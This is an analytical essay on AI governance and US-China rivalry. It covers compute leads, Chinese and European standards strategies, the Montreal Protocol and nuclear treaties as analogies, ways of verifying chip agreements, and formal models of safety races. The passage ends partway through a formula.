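Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead over China should be measured in computing power rather than months. On this view, the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, that power would provide more AI researchers and more simultaneous experiments, so the United States could slow down for a while and still recover. Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail, such as China pooling its computers while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls breaking down.

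Ordinary testing would set a country back far less than a long, deliberate slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety campaigners would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. If that is roughly right, a country doesn't need a large lead before it can require evaluations, and the argument that it must first secure one applies only to the slowdown.

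### Whether leaders slow down and followers speed up

A lead helps safety only if the leader gives up some of it. Anthropic has paid some costs for safety. Amodei reports that filters that block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and he worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators and has at times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead. These are the company's own accounts, and filters and evaluators add more expense than delay.

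Anthropic has been more cautious about a larger sacrifice. It said that a pause by one laboratory would only "change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). That follows from the first premise, but it also means that the leading company will wait for its competitors before it slows down much. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, replied that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit such a company. Still, a company that is behind has little to offer by slowing down, so a serious proposal of this kind would have to include the leader.

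The American government has shown less interest in giving up any of its lead. On 13 September 2026 Trump opposed a slowdown on the grounds that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would lose the country its competitive edge. But according to Amodei, a White House accord has since recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) says in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. That would be the clearest sign so far that the government will hold back American companies, although twenty days is a small part of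 a lead of several months.

A state that seeks a lead may also make its rival hurry. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which steps that one country considers defensive look aggressive to another, which arms itself in response. The reaction in China is consistent with this, as experts quoted by Qi in the state-run Global Times saw no real conflict between Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not, because both wanted to contain China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one.

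Amodei accepts a version of the point for companies and wrote in November that being ahead "also accelerates the field". For states, the size of the effect is uncertain. China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in 2017, five years before the United States restricted its access to advanced chips, so American policy did not create that ambition, though it may have made China more determined.

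### The Chinese version

China's government set out its doctrine in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The initiative's central principle is that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. The government opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' development. It asked those who supply AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and laws, and it supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution for AI. It also called for risk-based testing and for humans to keep control of AI.

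The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* notes that China released a longer Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American plan. The Chinese government described AI as an international public good and promised to help poorer countries with infrastructure, training and open-source technology. It also sought international coordination on risk testing, incident response and transparency, with the UN at the centre. Chinese leaders proposed a new AI cooperation body based in Shanghai.

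The doctrine responds to a real grievance. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI governance efforts outside the UN. People in those countries would suffer from an AI-aided epidemic as much as anyone, yet they have little say in the rules meant to prevent one. To them, a safety rule that reserves the best chips and models for the countries that already have them looks like a way to make the present ranking permanent. By contrast, a university in Laos can study an open-weight model, adapt it to the local language and keep using it after a quarrel with the supplier's government.

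These principles also suit a country that is behind. Free models win users away from American companies that charge for theirs, and an equal right to develop AI is an argument against chip controls. China restricts exports much as the United States does when it holds the scarce input. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Geopolitical Monitor argues that Beijing offers openness abroad while keeping strict control at home, and that data centres, networks and ready-made systems supplied by Chinese companies will make the countries that buy them dependent on China. The American export packages could create the same dependence. Both countries also train foreign workers in their own technology. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes an American-sponsored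 course in Burkina Faso and a Chinese one for trainees from Indonesia and Laos.

China's interest in standards is older than its AI diplomacy. After it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its manufacturers found that using foreign standards meant paying licence fees to foreign patent holders, and the government responded by promoting standards based on Chinese technology. Early attempts went badly. In 2006 the national members of the international standards bodies voted down WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless networks, in favour of an American-backed rival. China has since encouraged its companies to take part in the existing international bodies, while also promoting Chinese standards directly to countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, including some that lack the money or expertise to write their own.

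AI gave China a better opportunity because the international rules did not yet exist. According to Zhu (2024), in *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, a government standards institute wrote in 2018 that quick action could make the country a leader. Zhu finds that companies and research institutes do most of the drafting, while the state chooses the priorities, supplies resources and approves the results. The state has also appointed 23 companies to a "national AI team", whose members give smaller firms access to data, software and computing power. As the smaller firms come to depend on these platforms, the team members' methods become standard without a vote.

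The content of the Chinese standards gives some support to Wong and Fedasiuk. A 2024 national standard lists five main security risks in the data and output of generative AI, and the first is violating "core socialist values". The others are discrimination, breaches of commercial law, harm to other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of particular services such as medical advice. None of the five is a catastrophic risk. A broader framework that the government issued in September 2025 does cover loss of human control and help with biological and chemical weapons, so the Chinese approach combines political censorship with rules on the dangers that worry Western safety researchers. A foreign government could adopt the safety rules without the censorship if Beijing offered them separately.

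### The European version

The European Union has few leading AI developers, so its influence comes from its customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. A company that wants to sell to some 450 million Europeans must follow EU rules, and it often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two products. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already comply ask them to. The AI Act is built for this purpose, since it covers developers anywhere in the world that offer a model in the EU.

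European officials are open about the competitive aim. The European Commission's 2022 standardisation strategy treats standards as a source of competitiveness and "technological sovereignty" as well as a way to protect European values. The Commission also proposed that only delegates of national standards bodies should decide on its requests for new standards, which would keep foreign companies out of those decisions.

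For AI the evidence is mixed. In August 2025 the Commission published the first signatories of its code of practice for general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused to sign, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no major Chinese developer joined. Companies can also offer different products in different markets. In 2024 Meta withheld its new models that handle images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Whether a rule has effects abroad depends on the stage at which it applies. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a duty to test for weapons-related abilities before release benefits everyone, whereas the developer can limit its compliance with rules on labels or user data to the places that impose them.

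Governments have copied the EU's AI Act selectively. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, shares the Act's focus on risky uses and very large models, but its maximum fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), while the Act's highest fines reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The proposed delay gives other governments less reason to copy the Act.

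### Votes in the standards bodies

Most international standards for AI come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each country has one vote through its national standards body. A new project needs a majority in favour and at least five countries willing to work on it, the minimum for a committee of this size. The members then draft by consensus, so they must address sustained objections but need not all agree. A full draft passes if two thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 countries vote, eight objections backed by technical reasons are enough to stop a draft. The United States and China can each be outvoted.

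The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, gives governments more power. Companies can join and propose text, as Chinese firms have done for facial recognition. A purely technical standard can pass after four weeks if nobody raises a substantial objection. If it goes to a meeting instead, two governments can block it. Standards with consequences for regulation follow a stricter procedure, in which a single government can block approval.

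ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, shows what these procedures tend to produce. It sets out how an organisation should manage AI by setting a policy, assessing the risks and the effects on people, assigning responsibilities and continuing to improve. Auditors can certify compliance, and Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic both hold certificates. The standard does not specify how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or which tests a frontier model must pass. American, Chinese and European bodies could all accept it because each country's companies can comply while following their own government's policies.

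That makes ISO/IEC 42001 hard to use against a rival and weak as protection against catastrophe. It also did not satisfy the EU, where standards bodies began drafting a separate quality-management standard for the AI Act because ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organisation's own objectives, while the Act requires protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. International standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them, so a state that wants stricter rules still has to impose them through its own market, as the EU does, or attach them to its exports, as the United States and China do.

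## The view that self-interested rules can still reduce catastrophic risk

Governments that spread their safety rules through markets and exports usually expect to profit from them. Some scholars of environmental policy and arms control think this can help the rules succeed, because private advantage may supply political support that a safety rule would otherwise lack. The people a rule protects are scattered, and most of them will never learn that it saved them, whereas a company that expects to win a market will pay lobbyists for years. In the terms of the bootleggers and Baptists theory, those who support a rule on principle (the Baptists) may need the help of those who profit from it (the bootleggers) to get it passed.

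### When an author will back a rule

A simple condition describes the choice. The author of a rule has reason to back it when

*a* − *c* + *s* × Δ*p* × *L* > 0.

Here *a* is the author's competitive gain from the rule and *c* is the rule's cost to the author. *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, Δ*p* is how much the author expects the rule to lower the probability of that catastrophe, and *s* is the share of the loss the author would bear.

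Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 billion dollars and a rule would make it two percentage points less likely. A rule-maker that would bear half the loss values that reduction at 0.5 × 0.02 × 100, or 1 billion dollars. If the rule costs the rule-maker 3 billion and brings a competitive gain of 5 billion, the net benefit is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 billion, and the rule-maker supports it. Without the competitive gain, the net benefit is −2 billion, and the rule-maker does not. A company can lose at most its own value, however many people die, so it will often need a larger competitive gain than a state would.

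A rule's author may back it even when it costs the world more than it is worth. In this example, the lower risk is worth 2 billion dollars to everyone together, but the rule costs its author 3 billion. If the author's competitive gain comes entirely from its rivals, the world loses 1 billion overall. If the catastrophe would instead cost 200 billion, the lower risk would be worth 4 billion to everyone, including 2 billion to the author. The world would then gain 1 billion overall, but the author would lose 1 billion without a competitive gain. Private advantage is most useful in cases like this, where the rule costs more than the author's share of the benefit but less than the whole benefit.

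The same condition shows the danger of relying on self-interest. An empty rule might require every developer to buy a certificate from the author's own laboratory, which does not test for anything dangerous. If this rule brings the author 7 billion dollars, costs 3 billion and leaves the risk unchanged, it yields 4 billion, so the author prefers it to the useful rule, which yields 3 billion. A government could reverse that preference by letting other laboratories issue the certificate, if this cut the author's gain by more than 1 billion. But the government would first have to recognise that the rule was empty, and the author will describe both rules as safety measures.

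### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, resisted limits for more than a decade. It argued in a position statement that ozone would decline only gradually, so there was time to settle the science first.

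*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why DuPont changed its position on CFC regulation in 1986. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, which left American factories with spare capacity and kept prices low. The likely substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as the common CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers wouldn't pay such prices while CFCs were legal, so DuPont could move into this more profitable business only if governments restricted CFCs. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, company officials also expected strict American limits. A treaty would be milder than those limits and would bind DuPont's European competitors too.

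In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their production of CFCs over roughly a decade. The following March a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

The results are unusually clear. World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to calculations from UN data in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023). The amount of ozone missing over Antarctica peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. Weather made the loss greater in 2026, but NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and the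 atmosphere, judges that the long-term recovery is still on track.

Accounts differ on how much private advantage contributed to CFC regulation. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth stresses that in 1980 DuPont patented a way to make the leading substitute, and that the head of its CFC division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market". The blog post *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011) quotes Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, as saying that the advances showing that substitutes would work came after the political decision, and that companies made those advances because regulation was coming.

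Dugoua tested these accounts by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. Few did before 1987, and the number was not rising. Afterwards, patents rose by about 400% relative to a comparison group of industrial chemicals that do not affect ozone. A second method gave an increase of about 135%. The number of patents climbed gradually, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions would have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed the treaty.

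This makes it unlikely that DuPont had a product ready and simply wanted a law to help sell it. The evidence better fits the account of Maxwell and Briscoe, who claim only that DuPont knew which chemicals were promising and trusted its laboratories to develop them before others could. They also credit public alarm over the ozone hole. Dugoua adds that luck played a part, for example when President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, overruled members of his administration who opposed the treaty.

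Dugoua's findings also suggest that the cost *c* can fall after governments adopt a rule. A modest but binding limit on CFCs gave companies a reason to do research, and the research made a complete ban affordable. Governments kept the limit binding by restricting trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and threatening to ban products made with CFCs. They also created a fund to help poorer countries stop using CFCs, although they did not force DuPont and its competitors to license their technology.

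The companies' interests left gaps in the treaty. The 1987 text did not cover HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how producers expanded their output of one HCFC despite scientists' warnings. Governments had no research programmes of their own, so they relied on the same companies to tell them what was feasible. HFCs, another group of substitutes, do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate, and governments agreed to cut them only in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The WMO expects those cuts to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

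DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress limited HCFCs and taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs, and electronics manufacturers learned to clean circuit boards without buying DuPont's substitutes. By then the company could not easily withdraw its support for the phase-out. Governments may therefore be able to pass a rule with the help of companies that stand to gain from it, then take back some of those gains, though companies that expect this will be harder to win over.

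### The superpowers and the spread of nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, openly favours the most powerful of the states that drafted it. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept international inspections. In return, they would get access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate on disarmament.

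*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) explains the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both superpowers had found that the spread of nuclear weapons disrupted their alliances. By acting together, they shared the burden of enforcement, and neither had to fear that the other would exploit its restraint. They could coerce a few states only because most complied voluntarily, in exchange for the treaty's benefits. Coe and Vaynman found support for this in the negotiations and in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. Their theory implies that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier studies had found little effect.

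Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Nobody can tell from that number how many would have them without the treaty, but specialists generally think that American and Soviet pressure mattered. In *Article Review Forum 68*, Maddux (2017) introduces reviews of Coe and Vaynman's article and related work. One reviewer, the historian Hal Brands, considers American efforts relatively successful despite the failure with North Korea. Another, Leopoldo Nuti, puts more weight on the moment when each superpower became able to destroy the other, and on Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. Nuti's explanation relies on self-interest as much as Coe and Vaynman's does. The political scientist Francis Gavin, whom Maddux quotes, describes global security as at most a "welcome by-product" of American policy.

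The superpowers enforced the rule less firmly when it conflicted with other interests. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being", and Pakistan later built nuclear weapons.

The treaty did even less to restrain the superpowers. It gave them no deadline for disarmament, and the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. The arrangement also depends on cooperation between the states that benefit most from it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia could now undo it.

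### Arms control for advantage

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), Maurer uses newly opened archives to argue that American leaders used arms control talks to steer nuclear competition towards areas where their country was stronger. President Nixon and his advisers had to balance this aim against the wishes of officials who wanted cooperation, and they also had to persuade Congress. Maurer's article *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the ABM Treaty served several purposes at once, so people who wanted fewer weapons, a more stable balance or an American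 advantage could all support it.

The Soviet Union was adding launchers quickly, while the United States led in fitting several separately aimed warheads to one missile. The launcher freeze stopped the Soviet build-up but did not limit the number of warheads per missile.

The ABM Treaty kept the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, from building nationwide missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. That probably removed one reason to build more missiles, since each side would have wanted enough to overwhelm the other's defences. But the number of warheads rose for years after the treaty was signed in 1972. The American advantage in multiple warheads did not last, because Soviet engineers also mastered them and put them on larger missiles than the American ones.

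Verification helps to explain what the agreements covered. Satellites could count missile silos, but they could not see how many warheads a missile carried.

### What the successful rules had in common

Five conditions help to explain why these rules worked as far as they did.

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | NPT | SALT agreements of 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Scientists measured ozone loss directly | Nuclear tests were detectable, but the risk of war was not measurable | Launchers were countable, but the risk of war was not measurable |
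| Verifiable compliance | Producers reported their output | Inspectors visited declared sites but could miss secret ones | Satellites saw launchers but not warheads |
| Few producers | Fewer than half a dozen large companies | Few states could supply the technology | Two states |
| A substitute or payment for losers | New chemicals and a fund for poorer countries | Civil nuclear technology | Each side kept the weapons it valued most |
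| Limits on the author | DuPont had to stop making CFCs | The five nuclear states kept their weapons | Both sides limited defences and launchers but not warheads |

The Montreal Protocol came closest to meeting all five conditions and had the best results. Three famous cases cannot show which conditions are necessary, but they suggest where an AI agreement would be strong or weak.

AI comes closest to meeting the condition of few producers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. As a last resort, they could halt production.

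This control does not extend to finished models. A country that wanted more CFCs had to keep a factory running, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments also couldn't prove to one another that they had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Barnett therefore argues for preventing anyone from training such models.

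### Verifying an AI agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways states could check one another's large-scale use of AI chips.

- Security features inside the chips could keep a record of what the chips do.
- Devices attached to the cables between chips could intercept data and compare it with what the operator has declared.
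- Sensors could measure power use, to show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.
- Whistleblower programmes could encourage employees to report violations.
- Inspectors could interview employees and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies could look for hidden activity.

The methods that rely on people could begin soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more research and testing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often make up for immature technology. A government that will not admit foreign inspectors would have to wait for the technology to mature.

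Researchers are now proposing some of the missing verification methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. These would show whether exported chips stay where they should, who uses them and whether anyone uses them for prohibited work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's AI computers and the outside world, in a way that would not require rival states to agree on a processor they both trust. The records would help inspectors check a declared data centre but not find a secret one.

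Finding secret data centres is the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but could say which buildings housed the chips for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search by governments would find more. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

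Better algorithms will make that limit more of a problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100 chips today and the training time stays the same. Then 10,000 chips would be enough in about two years at the slowest estimated rate, or about seven months at the fastest. A secret project might then fit in a building that satellites would miss.

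An early agreement would therefore be easier to verify than a late one. If governments tracked all new chips from the start, inspectors would have to search only for chips sold before then. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips could not rule out research in small secret data centres. Monitoring could still keep a violator from using the results in the largest data centres.

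A limit on training could also shift competition elsewhere, as the launcher freeze did in 1972. Companies would have more reason to improve their algorithms or run models for longer on each problem, which can also make the models more capable. The plan Barnett describes would therefore restrict some research as well as large training runs. A country with better algorithms might gladly accept a limit on computation alone, which would give it an advantage while the danger kept growing.

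### The conditions that AI does not yet meet

No one can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe the way scientists measure ozone, so it is hard to recognise a rule that does not reduce that risk. Evaluations show some of what a model can do, but not how likely someone is to use it to kill many people. Baker and colleagues warn that states could verify perfectly that a model stayed below a compute threshold without knowing whether the threshold made anyone safer.

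It also makes agreement harder, because two governments may put very different values on Δ*p*. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument by the researcher Boudreaux that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Boudreaux thinks a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI stable. The 2026 attack by AI agents that changed Amodei's mind was a warning, but it did not give governments a number to track from year to year. The hotline between the United States and China could help them build a shared record of incidents.

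The states that would lose from AI rules have been offered little in return. Under Barnett's plan they could go on using existing models, which would reduce their losses. Baker and colleagues suggest another exchange. If the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it might replace some broad export bans with permitted sales. The buyers would get computing power and American companies would get revenue, much as the Montreal Protocol helped poorer countries and gave DuPont new customers. AI has no equivalent of the protocol's ozone fund, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that a club of advanced states could deepen the divide between its members and other states.

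AI rules do not always bind those who write them. American export controls do not bind American developers, whereas Barnett's plan would apply the same training limit to every participating state and subject all of them to inspection. Military data centres would be the most difficult exception. Barnett expects that governments may refuse to open them to inspectors, and even an honest government would then struggle to prove that it was not training a prohibited model there. If a treaty exempted those sites, the United States and China could secretly keep building the systems they had agreed to deny everyone else.

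## The view that rivalry weakens safety rules more than it distorts them

The Montreal Protocol and the nuclear treaties exist because powerful governments and companies found them useful, but competitors may also decide that they are better off without a rule. On this view, a state or company that fears losing a race will usually oppose, delay or repeal a safety rule, citing its rivals as the reason, rather than turn the rule against them. The difference matters because even a biased rule can prevent some attacks.

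### Win first, regulate later

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes this case at length. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month gained in AI development does more for national security than any safeguard could. A country that believes this will try to win the AI race before it writes safety rules.

American politicians of both parties describe AI development as a race. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Companies make similar arguments when they ask for lighter rules. OpenAI told the White House that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google also cited national security when it asked the federal government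 to override state laws on frontier models. Abiri thinks such language works because it turns a debate about costs and benefits into a question of national survival, which makes lenient rules look patriotic.

China has also loosened its rules, but more narrowly. Its July 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and political controls on content. American officials who describe Chinese developers as unregulated are therefore mistaken. Baidu, for example, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it.

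According to Abiri, sacrificing regulation makes sense only if three things are true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers considerably, and getting there first improves a country's security more than the missing safeguards weaken it.

As evidence against a lasting lead, Abiri cites a ranking based on users' preferences, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. Knowledge spreads through published research, leaks, open-weight models and researchers who change jobs. The figures are old by the standards of AI, but American models still lead by only months. A lead of a few months may still be valuable, especially if AI speeds up its own development.

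The evidence on delay is mixed. Abiri points out that median American drug review times fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator more money and fixed deadlines. A well-funded regulator works faster, but a 9.9-month review could still use up the whole American lead. Abiri also cites a survey in which investors welcomed clear regulation, but it concerned digital assets rather than AI. The better argument is that most proposed AI rules require much less than a drug trial. Astral Codex Ten's estimate that these rules would change the race by 1 or 2% is consistent with this.

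The last step of the argument gives the article its title. American developers might stop checking whether their models help people make biological weapons. If one of those models then leaked, as the weights of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023, a terrorist could use it against Americans as easily as against anyone else. Chinese officials would see a competitor moving faster and have a reason to relax their own checks, which would create a second source of danger for both countries. Neither country could protect itself by deregulating further. The argument is strongest for epidemics and loss of control, which cross borders. But much of Abiri's evidence about present dangers concerns disinformation, and labels on fake videos would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

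### Three rules that governments withdrew, attacked or delayed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and the White House called its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. A week later David Sacks wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". This case fits Abiri's argument well, because reporting test results takes a company little time. Revoking the order therefore lost the government useful information and sped up companies very little. Trump has not restored the order, but in 2026 his administration moved back towards testing models before release, notably with Executive Order 14409.

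The attempt to override state AI laws had a similar justification. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on such laws, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. After the Senate removed the ban, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the dispute continued into the 2026 elections. Companies that operate nationwide also have an ordinary commercial reason to prefer a single law, and a demanding federal law could protect the public better than a patchwork of state laws. The attempt would leave a gap in the rules only if Congress removed the state laws and put little in their place.

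In Europe, the competitive aim was to catch up. In April 2025 the European Commission said it wanted the EU to become a global leader in AI, and it asked companies how to reduce the AI Act's burden on smaller innovators. That November it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, beyond their planned start in August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for those built into products. One practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The EU did not postpone the duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

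### A model of the race

Economists and philosophers have tried to work out when competitors would give up safety for speed. In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

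A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* more than a rival's win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

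*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams and greater enmity both reduce safety. A higher *μ* increases it, because cutting corners then matters less compared with skill.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
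|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous in this model because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

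The percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. The model assumes that the first powerful AI settles the contest, that safety always costs speed, that the highest score always wins, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. No government sets a minimum safety level, so the model can show why competitors might need a rule but not whether they would accept one.

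### What changes when luck and reactions matter

The conclusion about knowledge is the one that later work has changed most. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the better-performing of two states usually wins, but not always. Two states that learn about each other may find that they are close and cut corners on safety, or find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to do so. In this model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. In the paper's main example, that happens once a lead of 0.1 wins more than about 65% of the time, on a scale where full safety lowers a state's performance by 1.

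They cite the missile race of the 1950s as a case where secrecy made an arms race worse. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. Governments that want to reduce panic over a rival's AI may therefore have a reason to support public evaluations.

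The effect of a lead also depends on how hostile the rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model in which a larger gap reduces the danger when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high. If that is right, pushing a hostile country further behind could make it more reckless.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. If AI capabilities get ahead of it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Two firms that start level would each earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever if the yearly risk from racing is above

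(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*),

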